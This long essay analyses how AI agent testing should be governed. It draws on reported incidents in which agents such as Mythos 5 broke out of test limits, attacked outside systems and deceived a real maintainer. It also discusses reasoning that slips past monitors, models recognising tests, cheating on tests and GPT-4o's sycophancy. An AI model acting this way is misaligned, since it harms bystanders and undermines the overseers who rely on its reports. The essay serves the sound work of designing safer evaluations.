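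The total number of cases is uncertain. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action in training or testing between July and October. By the executive's own tally, there were probably more than 80, about half of which reached an outside party. The tally is informal and Mitiga sells security services, but Anthropic's missed transcripts are a good reason to think the disclosed cases are incomplete.

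### What the testers changed afterwards

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened limits on internet access, set up monitoring during tests, and re-examined how it designs tests and their environments. On 1 October, it announced that it had made these changes with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

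Anthropic also paused its hacking tests and then resumed them under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened hacking safeguards:

- run tests in a sandbox without internet access unless there is a reason for an exception, and check the sandbox before every test
- have the model try to escape from the sandbox first, under close human supervision
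- make sure that the task is solvable, because a model stuck on an impossible task looks for other ways through
- tell the model what it may and may not do, as an instruction and not as a claim about its surroundings
- monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds

OpenAI says it paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. By November it was training its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

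On 16 October three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* groups them under five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies define a "control incident" as significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaches the operator's limits on its task or on human oversight. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The definition excludes actions an attacker causes by tricking the agent with hidden instructions, because the agencies count those actions as instructed.

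According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want senior leaders to approve starting or restarting a test only if they are satisfied with the risk. The agencies also want testers to share information about incidents and near-misses with the government and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible.

Each of these rules changed because of a result, within about three months. That compares well with research ethics, where American officials considered creating a central database of injuries to participants but dropped the idea. Near-miss reports are especially useful because near-misses are more common than disasters, so evaluators might collect enough of them to see a trend.

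It will still be hard to tell which change helped. Anthropic introduced better containment, new instructions and live monitoring at about the same time, much as the researchers in Gujarat changed four things about factory audits at once. Anthropic could separate some of the effects with little extra effort, because it runs so many tests. For example, it could run tests in a sealed sandbox, half with the old instructions and half with the new ones, and count how often the models try to leave.

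As with thalidomide, the visible mistake gets the attention, and nobody will see the dangerous ability that a more cautious test failed to find.

### Consent works for the people testers can name

Bystanders can't give or refuse consent, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. The model that published the malicious package had no information that the security firm existed, so Anthropic could hardly have asked the firm's permission.

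American research rules sometimes let an ethics board waive consent, for instance in psychology experiments that depend on deceiving participants. The study must carry no more than minimal risk and be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers should also explain the deception afterwards where appropriate. A test that sends a capable hacking model onto the open internet would fail the minimal-risk condition even if it met the others.

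A test can still be limited to systems whose owners have consented. AISI authorised its agents to attack only its own simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the agents' instructions named those networks and listed some systems as off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. The boundary therefore depended on how the agents interpreted their instructions. Such a limit protects people outside the test only if the model can't get beyond the consenting owners' systems.

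Consent works much better for paid testers. Red-teamers may spend their days prompting a model for descriptions of child abuse, torture or suicide to see what it will produce. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to content moderators who said viewing similar material had injured their mental health. An employer can tell testers what they will see, screen for people at particular risk and let anyone stop.

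The Nuremberg Code's right to stop the experiment is probably the most important safeguard for testers, but those who lose their pay or their next contract when they stop don't really have that right. Ethics boards also worry about payments so attractive that people ignore the risks. Paying testers by the hour, regardless of output, and offering other work to anyone who wants a break would partly solve both problems.

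When a company releases a model on trial, it can tell users that the product is experimental, and they can decide not to use it. Their consent covers only the risk to themselves. Other people can be harmed without having had that choice, such as a child whom a user treats on the model's bad advice or the victim of a convincing fraud that a user sends out.

### Who would have reviewed the test?

An American ethics board would probably not have reviewed a test like AISI's, even if AISI were American. The Common Rule defines a human subject, roughly, as someone researchers gather information about by interacting with them or using their private data. AISI was studying models, and although the software maintainer affected the result, nobody set out to learn about the maintainer.

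Boards also review only what counts as research. A company that releases a model on trial to improve its product can call this product development. According to Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*, Friesen and colleagues, who made recommendations on reviewing health research that involves AI, want review to depend on risk and uncertainty. Boards can't make that change themselves because regulators set the scope of review. Such a rule would cover a live hacking test and a trial release to millions of people, but probably not a chemistry quiz in a sealed environment.

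The Common Rule also tells boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, as Rethinking Clinical Trials, an online guide to medical research, points out. This makes sense if the worry is that boards will block studies whose conclusions they dislike. But a board for AI tests would need permission to consider such effects, because one obvious danger is that criminals will use what a published test reveals.

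Even a board with the right powers would have caught only some of the problems. AISI says that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An outside reviewer might well have asked why a decision about weaker models still applied, and a rule that approvals expire when a more capable model arrives would have forced AISI to reconsider. Reviewing Anthropic's plans would have achieved much less, because the plans described the models as having no internet access, and someone had to check the machines to see whether that was true. Ethics review had the same limit in the Rochester overdose of 1996.

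The American practices leave the decision to an organisation's own senior leaders, who may want the results quickly. The agencies also recommend having independent auditors and evaluators assess the controls, but an auditor's advice is weaker than a review board's veto. After the incidents, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all asked METR for an independent review, and OpenAI (2026) also asked Redwood Research. These reviews can improve later tests, but they come too late to protect the people affected by the earlier ones.

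It is much less clear whether a full review board would be worthwhile, because little is known about how ethics boards affect medical research. It would be reasonable to review only tests in which a capable agent could reach outsiders and has either live internet access or weakened safeguards.

### How much risk does the test need?

AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, and a stock of approved downloads would probably have met most of that need. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. Much of the risk therefore seems to have been unnecessary by the Belmont commission's standard, because it added little information about hacking ability.

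Faults in the task added to the risk. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models to overstep their limits, though some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. Checking that a task is solvable takes little work and also makes the score more meaningful.

A live test is harder to judge when it reveals something a sealed test would miss. AISI learned that a model would deceive strangers without being told to, which the institute had never seen happen in the real world. That information was important, but whether it was worth the risk depends on which decisions it could change and whether AISI could have learned it another way.

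Anthropic has tried simulation instead. It trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulated situations based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. A second model generated the result of every action, so nothing reached the outside world. The badly trained model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. Several of Anthropic's public models did much less of this in the same simulations. They may be safer than the badly trained model, or the simulation may have failed to bring out behavior that a live test would. Comparing the two kinds of test would require some live runs, ideally against systems whose owners had agreed.

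Repeating a test also changes the balance between information and harm. The first run in which an agent tried to deceive a real maintainer gave several organisations a reason to rewrite their rules. They would learn much less from a tenth such run, but it would put strangers at about the same risk. Testers who need live access could therefore start with a few runs and justify each further batch by what they still expect to learn, as drug companies do between phases of a trial.

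This reasoning also applies to paid testers. If 20 people have already shown that a model will describe torture in detail, a company gains little by having 200 more read such descriptions, and the company can use software to screen many of the remaining answers.

### Watching a test and stopping it

Drug trials often have a monitoring board of outside experts, who look at the results as they come in and can recommend ending the trial. AI testers had much less to rely on in early 2026. They often discovered what their models had done long after the event:

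| Incident | When it began | When the tester noticed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking test | 25 July | 28 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | 23 and 24 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August |
| A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 72 days later, according to TechRadar |

AISI was the quickest, but its alert came from general security monitoring, not from anything designed to follow the test. Staff looked at the agent's activity and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A monitor watching the agents from the beginning might have caught the first harmful message on 25 July.

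Live monitoring helps bystanders more than any form of consent, because it can protect people whom nobody has identified. Its weakness is false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches every bad run and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. Over Anthropic's 141,006 runs, it would raise about 141 false alarms along with the six real ones, so 96 percent of the alarms would be wrong. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the monitor. Anthropic found something like this in training, where reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks.

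It is probably best to end a suspicious run automatically and investigate afterward. That would be a bad policy in a cancer trial, because patients could lose a treatment that was helping them, but interrupting an AI run does little harm and testers can start it again. Anthropic's new monitor blocks the suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI left the decision to stop or continue an evaluation to the staff on duty. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents that were moving through the network by an improvised route. The staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, and the company disclosed the Hugging Face breach more than three weeks later. It isn't clear from Axios' account that stopping in June would have prevented the breach. But the staff, under pressure and with a test half finished, were making the kind of exception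 for themselves that rule consequentialists warn about.

A stopping rule is a commitment, made before a trial begins, to end it if a certain result appears. For a hacking test, the rule might be to end every run, on all models, as soon as one agent contacts a system outside the boundary. If each run had an independent 8 percent chance of going wrong, the first bad run would come after about 12 runs on average, and stopping there would avoid nearly all of the later ones. In practice, AISI's runs overlapped and the agents helped each other, so stopping would have spared fewer people than this calculation suggests, though it would also have stopped the agents from helping each other further.

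The American practices include shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failed controls and monitors that stop working. Before restarting agents, operators should check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. The agencies also suggest preserving as much of the model and its environment as investigators need to find out why something happened.

Testers might hope that the model itself will stop. In Anthropic's incidents, its newest model ended its attack when it concluded that the target was real. An older one, Opus 4.7, realised the same thing and carried on, and Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but talked itself out of it. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases, and AISI argues that good containment should not depend on the model's choices. (AISI later replayed its own incident to study these choices.)

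Monitoring should also work well for trial releases, as long as the model runs on the company's own servers, but the rules for these releases are less complete. Some early customers use Anthropic's Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards, and in August the company was still developing practices for them like those it already required of testers. Outsiders could therefore have been better protected against harm caused by testers than against harm caused by these customers.

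### Telling victims and making amends

A company can't change its stolen passwords if it doesn't know that a model has taken them. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first review had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them, three days after it had identified the last incident. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. AISI's agents had approached the maintainer on GitHub, and AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users involved.

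Other victims waited much longer. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Many organisations keep their security logs for only 90 days, so the evidence a victim needs may be gone by the time the notice arrives. A rule could require testers to notify anyone affected within a few days, even if the investigation isn't finished. California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to the authorities, but not to the people affected.

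The American practices tell AI companies to notify outside victims, but TechRadar complains that the agencies wrote the document for companies that train and test agents, although many of the organisations hit were doing neither. Testers can see a model's output and the commands it sent, but often only the victim can see what those commands did, so a good investigation needs records from both.

Research ethics is weaker on compensation than on disclosure. For studies with more than minimal risk, American rules require researchers to tell participants whether they would get compensation or treatment for an injury, but don't require researchers to offer either. Bystanders have a stronger case for compensation than participants, because they can't weigh the terms and decide whether to take part. Whoever runs a live test could buy insurance beforehand and pay for any clean-up. Paid testers are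 easier to compensate because their contracts can include counselling and sick pay.

### Could the model be a subject too?

All of these safeguards protect people from models. Some researchers also ask whether tests could wrong the model. *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from the rules for human subjects and discusses which of them would make sense for AI.

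The essay gives two reasons to care how tests treat models. First, if models have interests that matter morally, then deceiving them, manipulating their internal workings and putting them in distressing scenarios may be bad for them. The author thinks this is unlikely for current models but could change. Second, people may one day want to make a deal with a model whose aims differ from theirs, such as offering it something in return for cooperating. A model that knows testers often make false offers would have little reason to believe a real one.

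The proposal keeps the Belmont duty to avoid unnecessary harm. It changes the principle of justice by treating models as a vulnerable group that should have some protections and share in some of the benefits. It weakens the consent requirement the most, and would make the whole policy voluntary at first, to avoid holding back safety research with too much paperwork.

A model can't have an unlimited right to refuse, the author argues, because a model that hides its real aims would refuse the tests most likely to expose it. It could also give reasons that nobody can check, such as that the experiment would feel bad in a way it can't explain. The essay considers four compromises:

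- **A refusal budget.** The model may turn down perhaps 1 percent of experiments. This protects it well if a few experiments are far worse for it than the rest. It is safe for people only if no small group of tests is especially important.
- **A package deal.** The model agrees to all experiments or, most likely, the company doesn't deploy it. Employers make similar demands, but a person who turns down one job can look for another.
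- **A threshold.** Testers ask many copies of the model and drop the experiment if enough of them refuse. Copies that want to avoid scrutiny could coordinate their answers.
- **Sampling.** Testers keep asking copies until enough of them agree, and use only those.

Sampling a model until it agrees to a test resembles recruiting people for a study, where researchers keep asking until enough people volunteer and anyone is free to refuse. This is acceptable with people because the volunteers and the refusers are different individuals. It is unclear whether two copies of one model are different individuals. If they aren't, the tester is asking the same individual repeatedly until it says yes.

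A refusal budget of one percent would cover about 1,400 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed. If a model could choose which ones to skip, it could avoid nearly every test that gave it a chance to misbehave, and the public would bear the risk.

The proposal would also allow deception in defined cases, as ethics boards do in psychology, provided that testers document the exceptions and apply them consistently. A tester who always announced a test would learn little about how the model behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The strongest commitment would be never to deceive a model about deals. Testers would also watch for signs of distress during an experiment, overseen by someone outside the research team, and might tell the model afterwards that the bad events weren't real.

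Testers could also commit not to deceive models about whether they are connected to the real internet. This would have helped people in 2026, when Mythos 5 reasoned at one point that publishing its malicious package would be wrong if the internet were real, then decided that the internet was not real, partly because Anthropic had mistakenly told it so. Testers have good reason to be accurate about this even if models have no interests.

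Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, rejects the welfare argument. In a 2025 essay he wrote that there was no evidence that AI systems were conscious, and called work on their welfare premature and dangerous. One danger he sees is that people will come to believe that their chatbots suffer and will campaign for the chatbots' rights. If Suleyman is right, a refusal budget would give up useful tests without protecting anyone, and time spent monitoring models for distress would be better spent protecting testers and bystanders, who can certainly be harmed.

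The LessWrong author accepts that how far to go depends on how seriously people take model welfare, and suggests that a being might have welfare if it has preferences, even without conscious experience. On that view, a lack of evidence for consciousness is less decisive. Neither side can measure whether models have welfare. Until someone can, the parts of the proposal that take little effort, such as recording what testers promise a model and keeping those promises, are easier to defend than any right to refuse a test that protects people.

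## What do results so far show about AI testing rules?

Testing rules are meant to reduce harm once people are using a model. A rule can do that only if tests before release help predict how the model will behave afterwards, and if the rule changes what companies do. There is a fair amount of evidence on what tests predict, but very little on whether rules change what companies do.

### An update that users liked

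In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished the rollout on a Friday and began restoring the old version the following Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had been through the company's usual checks. Automated tests, including tests of behaviour, generally had good results. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and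 it released the update based on the automated and A/B test results.

An A/B test compares people with and without the change, so it is one of the better designs a company can use. OpenAI's test failed because it measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. OpenAI had also started training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it used the same kind of rating to help shape the update and then to evaluate it. A larger A/B test would probably have produced the same wrong result with less statistical uncertainty.

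OpenAI then changed its launch rule, saying it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough proxy or the testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. The new rule should catch more bad updates, but it will hold back some good ones. The testers' doubts were right in this one case, but that is weak evidence that they usually are. OpenAI could check whether they are by recording testers' doubts before every launch and comparing them with what users later complained about.

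### Checking forecasts against real use

One embarrassing episode can't show how often tests mislead. For that, someone has to predict how a model will behave, release it and count.

The safety scores companies publish are usually not predictions of this kind. OpenAI builds many of its test prompts from cases that its earlier models handled badly, because the older tests had become too easy. OpenAI warns in the system card for GPT-5.4, the safety document that accompanied the model, that the resulting error rates do not represent average use. Still, readers who see a new model beat an old one on these prompts will naturally expect it to misbehave less.

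Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked whether that is true of OpenAI's models and tried out an alternative:

1. Take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply.
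3. Have another model grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. The rates are the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 percent of the time. OpenAI's difficult test prompts were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. These figures cover only kinds of disallowed content, the one area where OpenAI had both methods. A rule that lets a company release a model because it scored better than the last one on such prompts would therefore have provided little protection against ordinary misbehaviour. Difficult prompts may still be good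 at finding rare and severe failures, which is their main purpose.

The simulation did much less well against the simpler method of assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after the model came out. The simulation was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average. Many rates were similar for the two models, so "no change" was often a good guess. Of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for eight.

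Some forecasts were badly wrong. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated setting and the real one. If the settings had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering might remove much of the error.

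Even a perfect forecast of this kind would measure harm only indirectly. It counts replies that a grader flags as bad in consumer conversations, and leaves out business customers and coding agents. It would also miss most rare disasters. If a model caused a catastrophe once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of including a catastrophe.

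The method is still useful for rules because it turns a safety claim into a forecast that people can check. A regulator could require a company to file its forecast before release and report the actual rates three months later. Outsiders could also make rough forecasts. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average when they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.8 when they used OpenAI's recent private data.

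### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts in every group of tests as tests, and also labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests. Many of the clues were obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The simulated conversations looked much more like real ones.

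A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works, so testers also read its chain of thought for remarks about being tested. GPT-5.2's chain of thought contained remarks suspecting a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of test samples, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018 percent of samples from real conversations.

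Rates of test awareness vary widely among other models. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14 percent of samples, and reasoned about how the tester would grade it in 48 percent. Forkast reports that Apollo found awareness in 43 percent of samples from an early version of GPT-5.5 and in 16 percent from its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop could mean that the newer model recognizes tests less often, or that it is less likely to write down that it has recognized one.

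In AISI's simulated hacking tasks, Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 percent of samples. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo and OpenAI, write that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Apollo cited this awareness as one reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Ivanov, a forum writer who quotes Anthropic's system card. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that reliable testing before release has become harder. A rule that sets a fixed pass mark may therefore offer less protection with each generation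 of models.

### What a model says and what it does

After Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project in July 2026, AISI investigated why. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment just before the model submitted its malicious code. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary to make room for further work. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the results of its actions. In separate runs, they asked the model whether the attack would harm anyone.

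With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary with instructions not to attack, and the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12 percent). With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depends on the question, and three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Even so, a developer could not have ruled out the attacks by asking its model about them. Question-and-answer tests are a poor basis for a rule about what agents do on long tasks.

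Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have let the model carry on. They suspect that training rewarded finishing the task, but describe their evidence for this as indirect.

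Such excuses can also cause a monitor that reads the model's reasoning to miss an attack, because the reasoning makes the attack look legitimate. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents for this reason.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran its own replay from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of runs and three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent.

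AISI also built 100 simulated hacking tasks and gave them to eight models to see whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
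| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 refrained mainly because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attempt it. A rule based only on the score would treat the two models alike.

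The good results for newer Claude models are also hard to interpret. Those models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test, and the researchers can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment rather than better test recognition. For GPT-6 Astra, suspicion may have made the results worse. In 89 percent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nothing was real.

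Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, because in July Mythos 5 said that a real person was part of a simulation. Testers would be wise to give less credit for good behaviour when the model says it is being tested.

### Scores that depend on the budget

A test result also depends on how much computing the tester lets the model use, which standard tests of AI agents cap. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the cap changes the model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the best models appear to be improving. Earlier that year, AISI and the testing company Irregular found that evaluators need large computing budgets to understand what recent models can do in hacking tests.

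A model's score can depend on the tester's budget, which is a problem for any rule with a threshold, such as the classified hacking benchmark under the June 2026 executive order. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it completes half the tasks. It might complete 40 percent on a small budget and 60 percent on one ten times as large, so the budget would decide whether the rule applied. A criminal gang or a foreign government could spend more than the tester did. Regulators could specify a budget close to what a serious attacker would spend, or ask for results at several budgets to see whether scores are still rising.

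AISI also found cheating in all of its hacking capability tests. If a model finds the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test, its score may overstate the ability the tester wanted to measure. The ability to exploit such flaws is also a concern.

### What companies promise in writing

If a testing rule changes what companies do, the first sign might be in the safety frameworks they publish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

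Whether a young industry should score well on standards from nuclear power is debatable, so comparing the companies with each other is more informative. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. This gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Companies could copy most of that from other industries without new science. Yet seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

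The frameworks were especially weak at defining how much risk is acceptable. Every company scored below 25 percent on this, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Most also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and their plans for loss of control mostly described research they hoped to do.

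Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. They checked whether each commitment was present, not whether it was any good, so the scores don't measure compliance or safety. Anthropic's framework scored highest, but seven months later an Anthropic model behaved worst in AISI's tests. That is only one case, but anyone using the scores to rank companies by safety should first check whether companies with higher scores have fewer incidents.

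### California's first year

The scores could be more useful as a baseline. Stelling and colleagues published them just before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Companies can now be fined by the state for breaking their own frameworks, so they might write more careful ones, or vaguer ones that are harder to break. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Changes like these should at least be easier to see now that companies have to justify them publicly.

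Scoring the same 12 frameworks again would show whether they had improved or got worse. Any company too small for the law's heavier duties could serve as a rough comparison, although it might copy larger companies.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of California's SB 53 by Scott Singer and colleagues, mostly discusses how to make the law work. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't help, while waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing information. A year after the law passed, however, California still had to make basic choices, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how to sort the incident reports. Singer and colleagues also want the state to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure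 it hears enough about serious incidents.

Until the state publishes its first annual incident report in 2027, outsiders can check compliance by seeing whether companies published the required documents. There is little evidence on whether the law led any company to test a model more thoroughly or hold one back. Most large developers already had frameworks, so they might have done much the same without it.

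### How much evaluators get to see

External evaluators' access is easier to observe because they often report how long they had to test a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators usually get days rather than weeks. Most have black-box access, meaning they can send the model requests and read its answers but can't look inside it. They also get limited information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

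Evaluators with brief, shallow access to a model are more likely to miss a dangerous ability because they had no time to improve their tools, or to exaggerate one because they couldn't repeat a surprising result. But with more access, an evaluator could leak trade secrets or details of the safeguards, and company staff have to spend more time supporting the work. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks as other industries do, for example with temporary accounts and secure reading rooms.

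Since 2025, the EU's Code of Practice has called for outside testers to get appropriate access to models, but it doesn't define "appropriate". Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, after the EU's duties had begun. A year later, SecureBio had four days to test OpenAI's Astra model. Charnock and colleagues see some improvement, such as more access to chains of thought and some longer evaluations. But companies were already inviting outside testers voluntarily, so it is hard to attribute either the improvement or the short testing periods to the Code.

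One proposal defines three levels of access for evaluators. The lightest, black-box access with little information, would suit a minor update. The middle level adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, and would suit a large jump in ability. The deepest gives evaluators the model's full internal workings and would apply when a release depends on their findings. These definitions would let a regulator count how often companies provided the right level. That count would be a good process measure, but it wouldn't show whether the extra access prevented any harm.

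People who rely on published results see even less than the evaluators do. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which developers averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency and no major developer adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model can score well on questions it saw in training, so outsiders often can't tell how much a good result means.

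### Recalls of AI medical devices

The FDA keeps a public record of recalls, which are cases where a company had to correct or withdraw a product. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025), Lee and colleagues checked this record for 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6 percent. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

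Most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation, meaning that nobody had reported testing them on patients or patient data. The FDA authorises most AI devices because they resemble one already on the market, and that route generally doesn't require a clinical trial. Requiring validation may therefore prevent recalls.

But this was an observational study, and devices with and without validation differ in other ways. If 80 percent of all AI devices lacked validation, then 80 percent of recalled devices would lack it even if validation made no difference, so the useful comparison is between the recall rates of devices with and without it. Recalls were also concentrated among publicly traded companies, which made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 percent of the recalls, possibly because more hospitals use their products and more people notice the faults.

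Recalls are also an indirect measure of harm to patients. A recall means that someone found a fault, which may or may not have hurt a patient, and a careful manufacturer may recall more devices than a careless one. The FDA could learn more about whether requiring validation makes devices safer by requiring it for some types of device before others and comparing injuries as well as recalls.

### Whether any rule has reduced harm

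No study has yet linked an AI testing rule to a reduction in harm. The available evidence measures something earlier in the chain, and usually lacks a good estimate of what would have happened without the rule:

| Evidence | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o withdrawal | Surrogate: behaviour in real use | The previous version of the model |
| OpenAI's forecasts | Surrogate: graded replies in real use | Older tests, and a guess of no change |
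| AISI's replay | Surrogate: behaviour in a simulation | The same model with different information |
| Framework scores | Written promises | Other companies' promises |
| SB 53's first year | Compliance | Nothing so far |
| Evaluators' access | Compliance | Nothing so far |
| Device recalls | Surrogate: faults found after sale | Devices with clinical validation |

The comparisons in the first three rows are fairly good, but they are between models or tests, not between what happens with a rule and what happens without it.

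The nearest thing to evidence that testing leads to safer use comes from OpenAI, which stopped using a new long-running model internally after a series of incidents. It built tests based on those incidents and reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. This suggests that a test can predict real behaviour if it closely resembles real failures. But OpenAI also retrained the model and started monitoring whole sequences of its actions, so the tests may deserve only part of the credit. The reported improvement was in the model's behaviour, and because OpenAI chose to adopt the tests, we can't tell from this case what a legal requirement would achieve at a less willing company.

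## When should a rule be adopted, tightened or dropped before its outcomes are known?

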